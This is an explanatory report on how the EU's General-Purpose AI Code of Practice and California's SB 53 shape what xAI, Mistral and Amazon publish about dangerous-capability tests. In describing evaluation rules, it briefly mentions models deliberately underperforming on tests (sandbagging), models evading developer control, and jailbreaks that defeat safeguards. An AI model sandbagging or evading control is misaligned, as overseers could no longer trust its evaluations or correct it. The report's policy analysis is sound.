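# How the EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Has Affected What xAI, Mistral and Amazon Disclose

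## The Code of Practice and which chapters each company signed

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, and offer them in the European Union. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025 to help these companies comply with the EU's AI Act. It has three chapters: Transparency, Copyright, and Safety and Security. The Commission lists Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI as signatories. xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

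A company that signs the Code commits to documenting its models in some detail, but most of that documentation goes to regulators and business customers. It is unclear whether the Code has led xAI, Mistral and Amazon to disclose more results from tests of dangerous capabilities, meaning whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or only more documents that describe company policy. The Code's effect is hard to isolate because US state laws, starting with California's SB 53, began to impose their own publication duties in January 2026.

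### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act calls a model "general-purpose" when it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and other companies can build it into their own products. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines gives a rough indicator, which is that training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of the arithmetic involved) and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The most advanced models form a smaller class called general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class when its training used more than 10^25 FLOP.

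Article 53 binds every provider, the Act's word for a company that puts a model on the market. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as it stood in July 2026, lists four duties. A provider must keep technical documentation of the model, including its testing process and evaluation results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must give a second set of documentation to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own systems. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training, the only one of these documents that has to be public. Developers that release a model's weights (its trained parameters) under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

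*Article 55*, reproduced in full on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. None of this has to be public either, so a developer could in principle test thoroughly for dangerous capabilities and comply with Article 55 without publishing any results. Both articles place whatever the authorities obtain under the Act's confidentiality rules.

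These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, which include requests for information, access to models and recalls, began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Much of what the three companies published under the Code therefore dates from before the Commission could enforce the duties.

### The three chapters and what a signature is worth

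The Code turns these fairly general duties into specific steps. Its Transparency and Copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and concern all providers. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55, so it concerns only the few companies with systemic-risk models.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the text over several drafts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, called the final version overly prescriptive, while a group of Members of the European Parliament alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute removals of elements on public transparency. If the lawmakers are right, an earlier draft would have made more information public, and the confidentiality in the final text was a late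 decision.

Companies that sign the Code mainly get an easier relationship with the regulator. In the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the AI Office promised signatories streamlined compliance and said it would focus enforcement on whether they keep to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign has to show compliance another way. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing, it must report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they suffice, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code's, and it may face more requests for information and for access to its models. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, added that signatories could expect smaller fines.

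Signing is still a loose commitment. A company may withdraw its signature at any time. The AI Office said it would treat signatories that had not implemented everything immediately as acting in good faith. The chapters also state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

A company may also sign only some chapters, as xAI did, but it loses the benefits that come with signing the others.

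### Who signed, and when

The AI Office invited signatures on 17 July 2025 and planned to publish the first list on 1 August, the day before the Act's duties began. xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign only part of the code. The next day the Commission named about 26 signatories, including Amazon and Mistral (Kroet, 2025). Meta had already refused to sign.

By 4 August, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 26 signatories, followed by a separate sentence on xAI. It said xAI had signed the Safety and Security chapter and would have to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". The list had 28 names in April 2026 and 21 by September, after the Commission removed eight, including Accexible, Humane Technology and Lawise, and added one without explanation. All three versions list Amazon and Mistral and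 include the same sentence on xAI.

The list does not break signatures down by chapter, so it is unclear whether Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code. For a company with a systemic-risk model, an unqualified name probably means a full signature. The Commission noted xAI's exception, and a company that left out the safety chapter would, like xAI, have to show compliance by other means. But the Commission's FAQ on signing makes that chapter optional for providers that neither develop a systemic-risk model nor intend to, so an unqualified name could also belong to a company that signed only the Transparency and Copyright chapters.

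The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, reports that most signatories have joined and that the AI Office published a list of participants along with the rules of procedure. Membership is optional for companies that signed the Code, so joining does not by itself show which chapters a company accepted. Whether Amazon's and Mistral's signatures cover the Safety and Security chapter remains unconfirmed, and the companies' own safety documents are better evidence on this than anything on the Commission's page.

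### What xAI declined, and why

xAI gave its reasons in a post on X, which Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, reported for Reuters. The company said it supported AI safety and would sign that chapter. Other parts of the Act and the Code, it said, contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and the copyright provisions were an over-reach. xAI did not say which transparency requirements it had in mind, and it did not answer a question from Reuters, sent outside business hours, about whether it would sign the other two chapters.

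Refusing the Transparency chapter on grounds of innovation is strange, because much of it restates Article 53, which binds xAI whether or not it signs. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) sets out three measures. Signatories document each model and keep old versions of the documentation for ten years. They give the documentation to the AI Office on request and to downstream providers, whose further questions they normally answer within 14 days. They also control the documentation's quality and security.

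The documentation follows a template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, with boxes to show who may receive each item. The form covers the model's architecture and size, its licence and intended uses, the origin of its training data, and the computation and energy used in training. Some items are only for the AI Office, including the exact number of parameters, for which downstream providers get a range. The AI Office must give a legal basis for a request and may ask only for items strictly necessary to its task. The form has no item for the results of dangerous capability evaluations. The Act requires extra documentation for systemic-risk models, but Oliver and Bommasani note that the Code covers this in the Safety and Security chapter, which xAI signed.

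The Transparency chapter requires very little disclosure to the general public. Signatories must publish contact details through which the AI Office and downstream providers can request information, but the chapter only encourages them to "consider" disclosing the rest. A signatory could therefore complete the entire form and publish only its contact details.

The Copyright chapter requires more public disclosure, but on a different subject. Signatories commit to adopting a copyright policy and making specific people responsible for it. They also commit not to get around paywalls when collecting data, and to keep their web crawlers (programs that gather pages for training) away from sites known for piracy. They must let rights holders find out which crawlers they use and how those crawlers treat robots.txt, the file in which a website states what automated visitors may collect. The AI Office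 discussed that last duty with signatories in July 2026, according to the CADE Project's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*.

Because xAI did not sign two of the chapters, authors and publishers lose some information, and downstream companies may lose a standard format and a deadline for answers. The public loses almost no reporting on dangerous capabilities, so the missing signatures would not explain a thin safety report from xAI.

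The Commission has not described what xAI offered as "alternative adequate means" in place of the two chapters, and no gap analysis from xAI is public. Under Article 53, a provider demonstrates its alternative means to the Commission, which assesses them, but neither side has to publish them. Article 53 does require every provider to publish a summary of its training content.

### Framework, Model Report, model card, transparency report

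Developers and regulators use several similar names for safety documents, and it is easy to mistake a company's published plan for evidence.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to write a framework, a company-wide document on how they will assess and manage severe risks. The framework must describe the company's processes and its "systemic risk tiers", levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards. It must also estimate when the company's models will pass the highest tier reached so far. A framework can meet these requirements without including results for any model.

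A signatory of the safety chapter submits what the Code calls a Model Report to the AI Office before it puts a model on the market. The report covers that model's risks, tests and safeguards, and it includes test results, but it is written for the regulator.

A model card, or system card, is a document a developer publishes about one model. Unless a law sets its content, the developer decides what to include, so a card may range from two paragraphs on intended use to hundreds of pages of test results. A transparency report is the public document that SB 53 requires from large developers when they deploy a new frontier model. Developers can meet this requirement within a model card, which is one reason the labels on recent documents don't reliably show why a company wrote them.

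The Code's Model Report is confidential, but researchers often use "model report" for any public document of this kind. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses the term as a synonym for model cards and system cards.

### Six tests of a substantive capability report

McCaslin and colleagues tried to work out how a reader can tell whether a safety document contains usable evidence, a question that also arises here. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and produced STREAM, a checklist of 28 criteria in six categories. It covers tests in which a model works through a fixed set of questions or tasks on chemical and biological weapons. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), by other researchers, compares three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the criteria.

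The full checklist is too detailed for xAI, Mistral and Amazon. Their documents cover cyberattacks and other risks besides chemistry and biology, and a document with no results would fail most of the 28 criteria for that reason alone. Six simpler tests distinguish a capability report from a policy document.

| Test | What counts as a pass | Nearest STREAM criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Named method | The developer names the benchmark, exercise or study and explains what it measures | Threat model, number and type of test items, scoring method |
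| Numerical result | The document gives at least one score for the model in question | Mean or maximum score, with uncertainty and number of runs |
| Pre-mitigation testing | At least one result comes from the model with its production safeguards switched off | Which safeguards were active during testing |
| Published threshold | The public can compare the result with a level the developer set for adding safeguards or withholding the model | Which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability |
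| Identified outside testers | The document names an organisation or expert outside the company who tested the model | None |
| Publication by release | The document is public no later than the model | None |

The first two tests are the minimum. A statement that the model "did not reach" a dangerous level fails the second if it gives no score, because outsiders can't check it.

Pre-mitigation testing deserves the most weight. A low score on a biology test may mean that the model lacks the knowledge, that testers did not get its best performance, or that it refused to answer. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a developer who reports only results from a safeguarded model can make it look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards. A refusal rate is useful evidence about safeguards but not about capability. STREAM is more lenient and asks only that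 the developer disclose which safeguards were on.

A score also needs a point of comparison. If a model answers 60% of a set of virology questions correctly, nobody outside the company can tell whether that is alarming without a threshold, or at least an expert's score on the same questions. The threshold may be in the framework and the score in the model card, as long as both are public and concern the same capability. This is the only one of the six tests that a framework can help a company pass. STREAM goes further and calls for a comparison with human performance, or an explanation of why that would not make sense.

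STREAM has no criterion for outside testers, but it recommends that a developer who withholds sensitive details should show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the report. Some developers already share details of their evaluations with such institutes in private. That may well make the models safer, but readers who don't know who tested a model or what they found have to rely on the developer's own account.

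The timing of disclosure matters because people decide whether to use a model, or worry about it, when it is released. Timing matters most for models with downloadable weights, because a developer cannot recall copies that others already have.

These six tests set a lower bar than STREAM in most respects. They do not require sample questions, details of how graders marked the answers, or a statement of what evidence would prove the developer's conclusion wrong, so a document could pass all six and still disappoint a specialist. Like STREAM, they measure how well a company reports its evaluations, not whether the evaluations were any good, a limit that McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge in STREAM.

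The Code's confidential Model Report would do rather well against the same six. Samwald and colleagues ask for all relevant evaluation results, with an account of how testers ran and scored each evaluation. They also ask for the tiers the company used to judge risks, any available reports from outside evaluators, and a comparison between the risks with safeguards in place and the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full capabilities. The Model Report is due before the model reaches the market. A signatory that follows the safety chapter should therefore already hold most of what a substantive public report needs.

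## What a signatory must send to the AI Office and what it must publish

The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments, and only the last requires a company to publish anything about the risks of its models. The other nine cover internal work and documents for the AI Office. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the full text and a statement from the experts who drafted it. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these obligations.

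### The framework

Commitment 1 requires a signatory to have a framework in place before it releases a model. The framework must set out the risk tiers that serve as the company's thresholds, the points in development (such as a certain amount of training computation) at which the company will run quick tests, and whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions. The Code requires only a "high-level description" of the company's processes and safeguards, so a fairly general framework can comply.

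The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before release, and no later than four weeks after it notifies the Commission that the model has systemic risk. It must send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. It must also review the framework at least every 12 months, and the review must cover any times the company did not follow the framework, and why. The duty to notify the AI Office covers the framework and its updates, but not the review.

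The framework must also describe who in the company is responsible for managing risk, the subject of Commitment 8. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on interpreting that commitment, lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. A larger company can meet part of this by appointing an executive who monitors risk and does not run research or product development.

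### From a list of risks to a release decision

Before releasing a model, a signatory must complete a full risk assessment, which must cover four risks. The first is that the model enables chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for instance by making it much easier for a malicious person to design or acquire such weapons. The second is loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

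The company must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm might occur.

Next, the company analyses the risk by gathering background information, testing the model, working out how it could cause harm, and estimating how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". Some of this work is still unsettled. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the Signatory Taskforce spent part of its third meeting on how to identify manipulation scenarios and forecast future capabilities.

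The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable by comparing them with its thresholds. For the four compulsory risks, the thresholds must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and at least one must be higher than any level the model has reached. The company must leave a safety margin in case its testers missed something or users find a way around the safeguards. If a risk is unacceptable, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

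These steps are demanding, but the company both sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has passed them. The chapter does not fix a level of skill in virology or hacking at which every developer must stop, and it does not guarantee that outsiders will see the thresholds or the results.

### Evaluation standards and outside evaluators

The chapter is stricter about how companies test. Evaluations must be at least state of the art, and other researchers should be able to reproduce them. Testers must try to draw out the model's full abilities (elicitation) with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it. They must also reduce the chance that the model deliberately performs below its ability (sandbagging).

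Testing teams must have adequate time, which the chapter treats as 20 business days for most risks and methods. They must also have adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" version not trained to refuse requests. A signatory that follows these standards should nearly always have pre-mitigation results, whether or not it publishes them.

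Outside evaluators with no financial or other dependence on the company must also test the model, with two exceptions. The company does not need them if the model qualifies, under separate rules, as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one. It can also go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

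After release, the company must keep monitoring the model. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. The company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules on responsible testing and publish what they find, and it normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

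This may be the most promising way for capability evidence to become public under the Code, because the evaluators write up their own findings. But the company chooses the evaluators, the Code does not put a number on "adequate", and models in the "similarly safe or safer" category are exempt here too. The company must at least publish its criteria for selecting evaluators, so anyone can check whether it has.

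### The Model Report

The company must report all of this work in the Model Report, which Commitment 7 requires. Besides the test results and methods, the report describes the model, how the company trained it and how it is intended to behave, and includes its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything). The company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and describe what conditions would invalidate that justification. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

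Several items in the report would let the AI Office check the company's conclusions. For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. Where human baselines exist, the company must compare the model's scores with them. Confidentiality agreements can limit what it passes on from outside evaluators. If it used no outside evaluators, it must explain why. Smaller companies may give less detail where their size requires it.

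Only national security law can justify redactions in the AI Office's copy. A company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after the model goes on the market if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company supplies an interim report at once. The interim report needs to contain only the justification for release and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. It can omit the full test results, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office sees them.

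A company must update its report when something seriously undermines the original justification, such as a serious incident, a new way of using the model or a marked change in its capabilities. If the company causes the change by deliberately modifying the model, it must finish the update before releasing the new version. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. A model is exempt from the six-month update if nothing has changed, a more capable model will replace it within a month, or it is in the "similarly safe or safer" category for every risk.

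Commitment 9 sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The chapter does not require the company to publish any of these reports.

### Models that count as "similarly safe or safer"

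This category spares companies from assessing every minor variant of a model from scratch. The new model must meet three conditions when compared with a "safe reference model". It must not raise any materially different risk scenario. It must score no higher on light-weight benchmarks of both general and dangerous capabilities, although the company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. And it must have no other known difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make it materially riskier.

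A company that uses the exemption must still send the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model qualifies. It does not have to arrange outside evaluation before or after release, provide six-monthly updates, or publish a summary.

A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment and have a Model Report at the AI Office. However, a model that was on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 can also serve as one if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A company could therefore justify a lighter assessment by pointing to a model that it never assessed under the Code. The benchmark condition limits this, since a new flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessor would not qualify for the lighter assessment.

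### The condition on publication

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summarised versions of their framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose publication would undermine their safeguards or security. A summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and safeguards. A model in the "similarly safe or safer" category needs no public summary, and if all of a company's models are in that category, its framework doesn't need one either.

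The measure does not define when publication is "necessary", so the company initially decides. A company that has assessed its model thoroughly and reported to the AI Office could read the term narrowly and argue that publication would add nothing. A broader reading seems closer to the text's purpose, though the wording allows both. Under the chapter's recitals, signatories are to interpret its terms in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk, and independent researchers can do little to help with that without published information.

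| Subject | In the Model Report | In a public summary, where one is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | All relevant results, with methods, scoring and any human baselines | A high-level description of the assessment results |
| Sample answers | At least five random samples for each relevant evaluation | Not required |
| Outside evaluators | Available reports, or an explanation of why there were none | Not required |
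| Release decision | A detailed justification and the conditions under which it would fail | Not required |
| Safeguards | A description of each one and its limitations | A high-level description |
| Deadline | Release, or up to 15 business days later | None stated |

Even on the broader reading, a company can publish a summary without a single score, and can do so months after release.

### An invented example

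In this invented example, a company is about to release a new model and tests whether the model could help someone work with dangerous viruses. The test has 200 practical questions about laboratory virology, and trained virologists get 82 right on average. With its safeguards on, the model refuses most of the questions and gets 18 right. With the safeguards off, and with search tools and careful prompting, it gets 132 right. The company's framework sets a threshold at the virologists' average, so the score of 132 exceeds it and the model needs stronger safeguards.

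The company has a record of every answer from every run, including quick tests from earlier in training, but the Model Report only has to include results relevant to understanding the risk. The result of 132 clearly belongs in the report, with the method and the virologists' average. The company may leave out the earlier tests if it considers them irrelevant, and it may also leave out all but five of the model's 200 answers.

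The company then sends the Model Report to the AI Office without redactions. If it uses the permitted delay, it first sends an interim report, in which it must justify the release but can leave out the full results. For up to three weeks, officials may know that the company considers the biological risk acceptable without knowing that the model outscored the virologists.

The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what the company submits to the AI Office, including the score, and the chapter does not require the Office to publish any of it. Whether the public learns more depends on the company's own summary.

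The company might decide that a summary is not necessary and publish nothing. Or it might write that it tested the model for biological risks and found the remaining risk acceptable with its new safeguards in place. That would probably satisfy Measure 10.2 as a high-level description of the result, but it would leave out the name of the test, both scores, the threshold and any outside evaluators. The company could publish the same sentence about a model that got only 18 questions right with its safeguards off.

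Some months later the company releases a smaller model that gets 130 questions right with the safeguards off. If it meets the other conditions, it is "similarly safe" to the first model, and the company doesn't have to publish a summary, although the smaller model also outscores the virologists.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Until the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Office could do little more than talk to companies about their duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the Office's approach in that period as very cooperative. He runs a firm that represents AI providers in the EU, so he saw this from the companies' side.

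Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission can now require providers to supply the documentation they keep under Articles 53 and 55, as well as any other information it needs to assess compliance. It can also test models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, allows it to demand access to a model's weights and source code, including access beyond what the company's own employees have. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market because of an apparent infringement, before it opens formal proceedings.

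Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The listed grounds include breaching the Act, ignoring a request for information, and giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, but not failing to publish a summary. Article 55 does not require publication and the Code is voluntary, so the Commission probably could not fine a signatory for that failure alone.

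According to Mätzler, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which must be wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that some of the requests went to developers of the "most advanced" models. Those requests covered how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

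Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not sent the safety questions to all providers because it was already in close dialogue with some of them. It is therefore unclear whether xAI, Mistral or Amazon received any. Mistral was one of five companies that did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

Mondaq explains that the requests are binding, despite their title "Simple request for information", because they concern general-purpose models and fall under Article 91. It adds that companies may decline a "simple" request about certain AI systems. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that did not answer the first.

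As Virkkunen described them, the requests were mostly about security and procedure, and she did not mention test scores. The AI Office may also have asked for scores, since Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, which covers model evaluation. Either way, the answers go to the regulator, and the implementing regulation bars the Commission from disclosing business secrets and other confidential information it obtains for formal proceedings, except where it must give the parties access.

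### Should the reports be confidential?

The best argument for confidentiality is security. A full Model Report describes the limitations of a company's safeguards and how the company protects the model's weights, and its sample answers may include dangerous technical detail. Publishing this would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Even publishing only a score can do some harm if a would-be attacker can use it to choose which model to try, particularly when anyone can download the weights.

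The other main argument for confidentiality is that companies may be more willing to describe a near miss or a worrying result if competitors, journalists and claimants' lawyers will not read about it. Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports, citing Commission officials, that OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about security incidents in the summer of 2026 before making them public. This suggests that companies will talk to a regulator early, but it is weak evidence that candour depends on confidentiality, because both companies later disclosed the incidents.

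The main objection is that nobody outside the company and the AI Office sees the results, so independent researchers cannot spot problems with them. Benchmarks contain errors, testers fail to draw out a model's full abilities, and companies have an interest in reassuring interpretations. Scrutiny therefore depends on whether the AI Office has enough skilled people to read the reports critically. In 2025 the chapter's drafters called for 100 staff in the office's AI safety unit and 200 to implement the Act as a whole, and warned that the Commission's recruitment rules made it hard to hire leading technical experts. The EU added 38 people to the AI Office as the enforcement powers took effect, according to Financial Express.

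The case for secrecy is convincing for security measures, hazardous sample answers and the details of safeguards. It is much weaker for the name of a benchmark, an overall score, the threshold it relates to and the identity of the outside testers. A company could publish these without revealing much sensitive information, and could remove the rest under Measure 10.2. The chapter includes a publicly accessible link as one way to deliver the Model Report to the AI Office, so a signatory that publishes almost nothing does so by choice.

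## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a report on the risks of each new frontier model by the day they release it. The Code mostly lets companies decide whether to do so. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a broader bill, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes it as lighter than the vetoed bill and says companies can fill in the details of its requirements as they establish best practices. Developers can therefore decide how much evidence to include in the report.

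### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share a controlling owner with it.

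The compute threshold, 10^26 operations, is ten times the EU's. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would be presumed to have systemic risk under the AI Act, but SB 53 would not apply to it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful of models exceed 10^26 today and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

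The distinction between the two classes of developer matters a great deal here, because only large frontier developers have to publish anything about risk.

### The framework and the transparency report

A large frontier developer must publish a framework on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities, using third parties to assess risks, securing model weights, and managing risks from using its own models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change.

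The framework concerns "catastrophic risk", which is narrower than the Code's systemic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
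- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

This list does not include harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four compulsory risks. As worded, the second item also does not cover a model that helps a human hacker who stays in charge of the attack. A developer could therefore leave some of the most common cybersecurity tests out of its report and still comply.

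A frontier developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every frontier developer must include seven basic items, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company, none of which concerns dangerous capabilities. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow its framework.

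SB 53 does not specify what a summary of results must contain. Of the six tests for a substantive capability report, it guarantees only the last, that the report is published by the time the model is released. A developer does not have to name its benchmarks, give a score or test the model with its safeguards off. The developer must describe how it defines thresholds, but could probably do so too vaguely for anyone to compare them with results. It must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it does not have to name them and can comply by stating that there were none.

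The invented company whose model answered 132 of 200 virology questions would have to publish more under SB 53 than under the Code. By release day, it would have to publish a summary of its biological risk assessment and the result. It could probably say that the model had crossed the company's threshold and that it had added safeguards as a result, without giving the score of 132 or the virologists' average of 82. Readers would still learn something important that the Code's summary might leave out. The company would also have to report on its smaller follow-up model if training it used more than 10^26 operations, since SB 53 has no exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer".

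### Redactions, confidential filings and penalties

A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is useful because readers at least learn that something is missing. But a company can avoid having to explain a missing score by never including it in the summary.

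Some information goes only to the state. A large frontier developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These filings are exempt from California's public records law.

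SB 53 does not require developers to send California their full test results for the models they release, so state officials may have little else to check the public summary against. Under the Code, the AI Office receives detailed evidence, but the public may get nothing.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the law, which allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation against a large frontier developer that fails to publish a compliant document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, so a company below the revenue threshold appears to face no civil penalty even if it publishes no report.

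The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report dangers or violations. This protection may matter more than the fines, because an employee who has seen the full test results is well placed to notice a misleading summary.

Penalties for false statements make a published summary somewhat more credible. If a company writes that its model stayed below a threshold when its own tests showed otherwise, it risks a lawsuit, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty for breaking a framework turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because vague commitments are harder to break.

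| Subject | The Code's Safety and Security chapter | SB 53, for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Public report on each model | A summary, only where "necessary" to assess or reduce risk | Mandatory |
| Deadline for publication | None stated | Deployment |
| Test results | Full results to the AI Office | A public summary, with no duty to send full results to the state |
| Standards for testing | State of the art, with adequate time, access and elicitation | None |
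| Thresholds | Set by the company, measurable for four risks | Set by the company, which describes its approach |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with exceptions | Not required, but the report must state the extent of their involvement |

The Code is much more demanding about the quality of testing, and SB 53 about publication.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adds very little to what the public will see. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the act requires the same framework and transparency report as SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk.

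New York's law differs from California's mostly in what developers must tell the state. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement gives the company's identity, contact details and, for privately held companies, ownership. Large frontier developers must also pay a share of the department's cost of administering these disclosures. New York requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

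The size of New York's fines is less certain. The version signed in December 2025 allowed up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Mondaq noted at the time that the governor's press release listed $1 million and $3 million instead, which suggested that the amendment would lower the fines.

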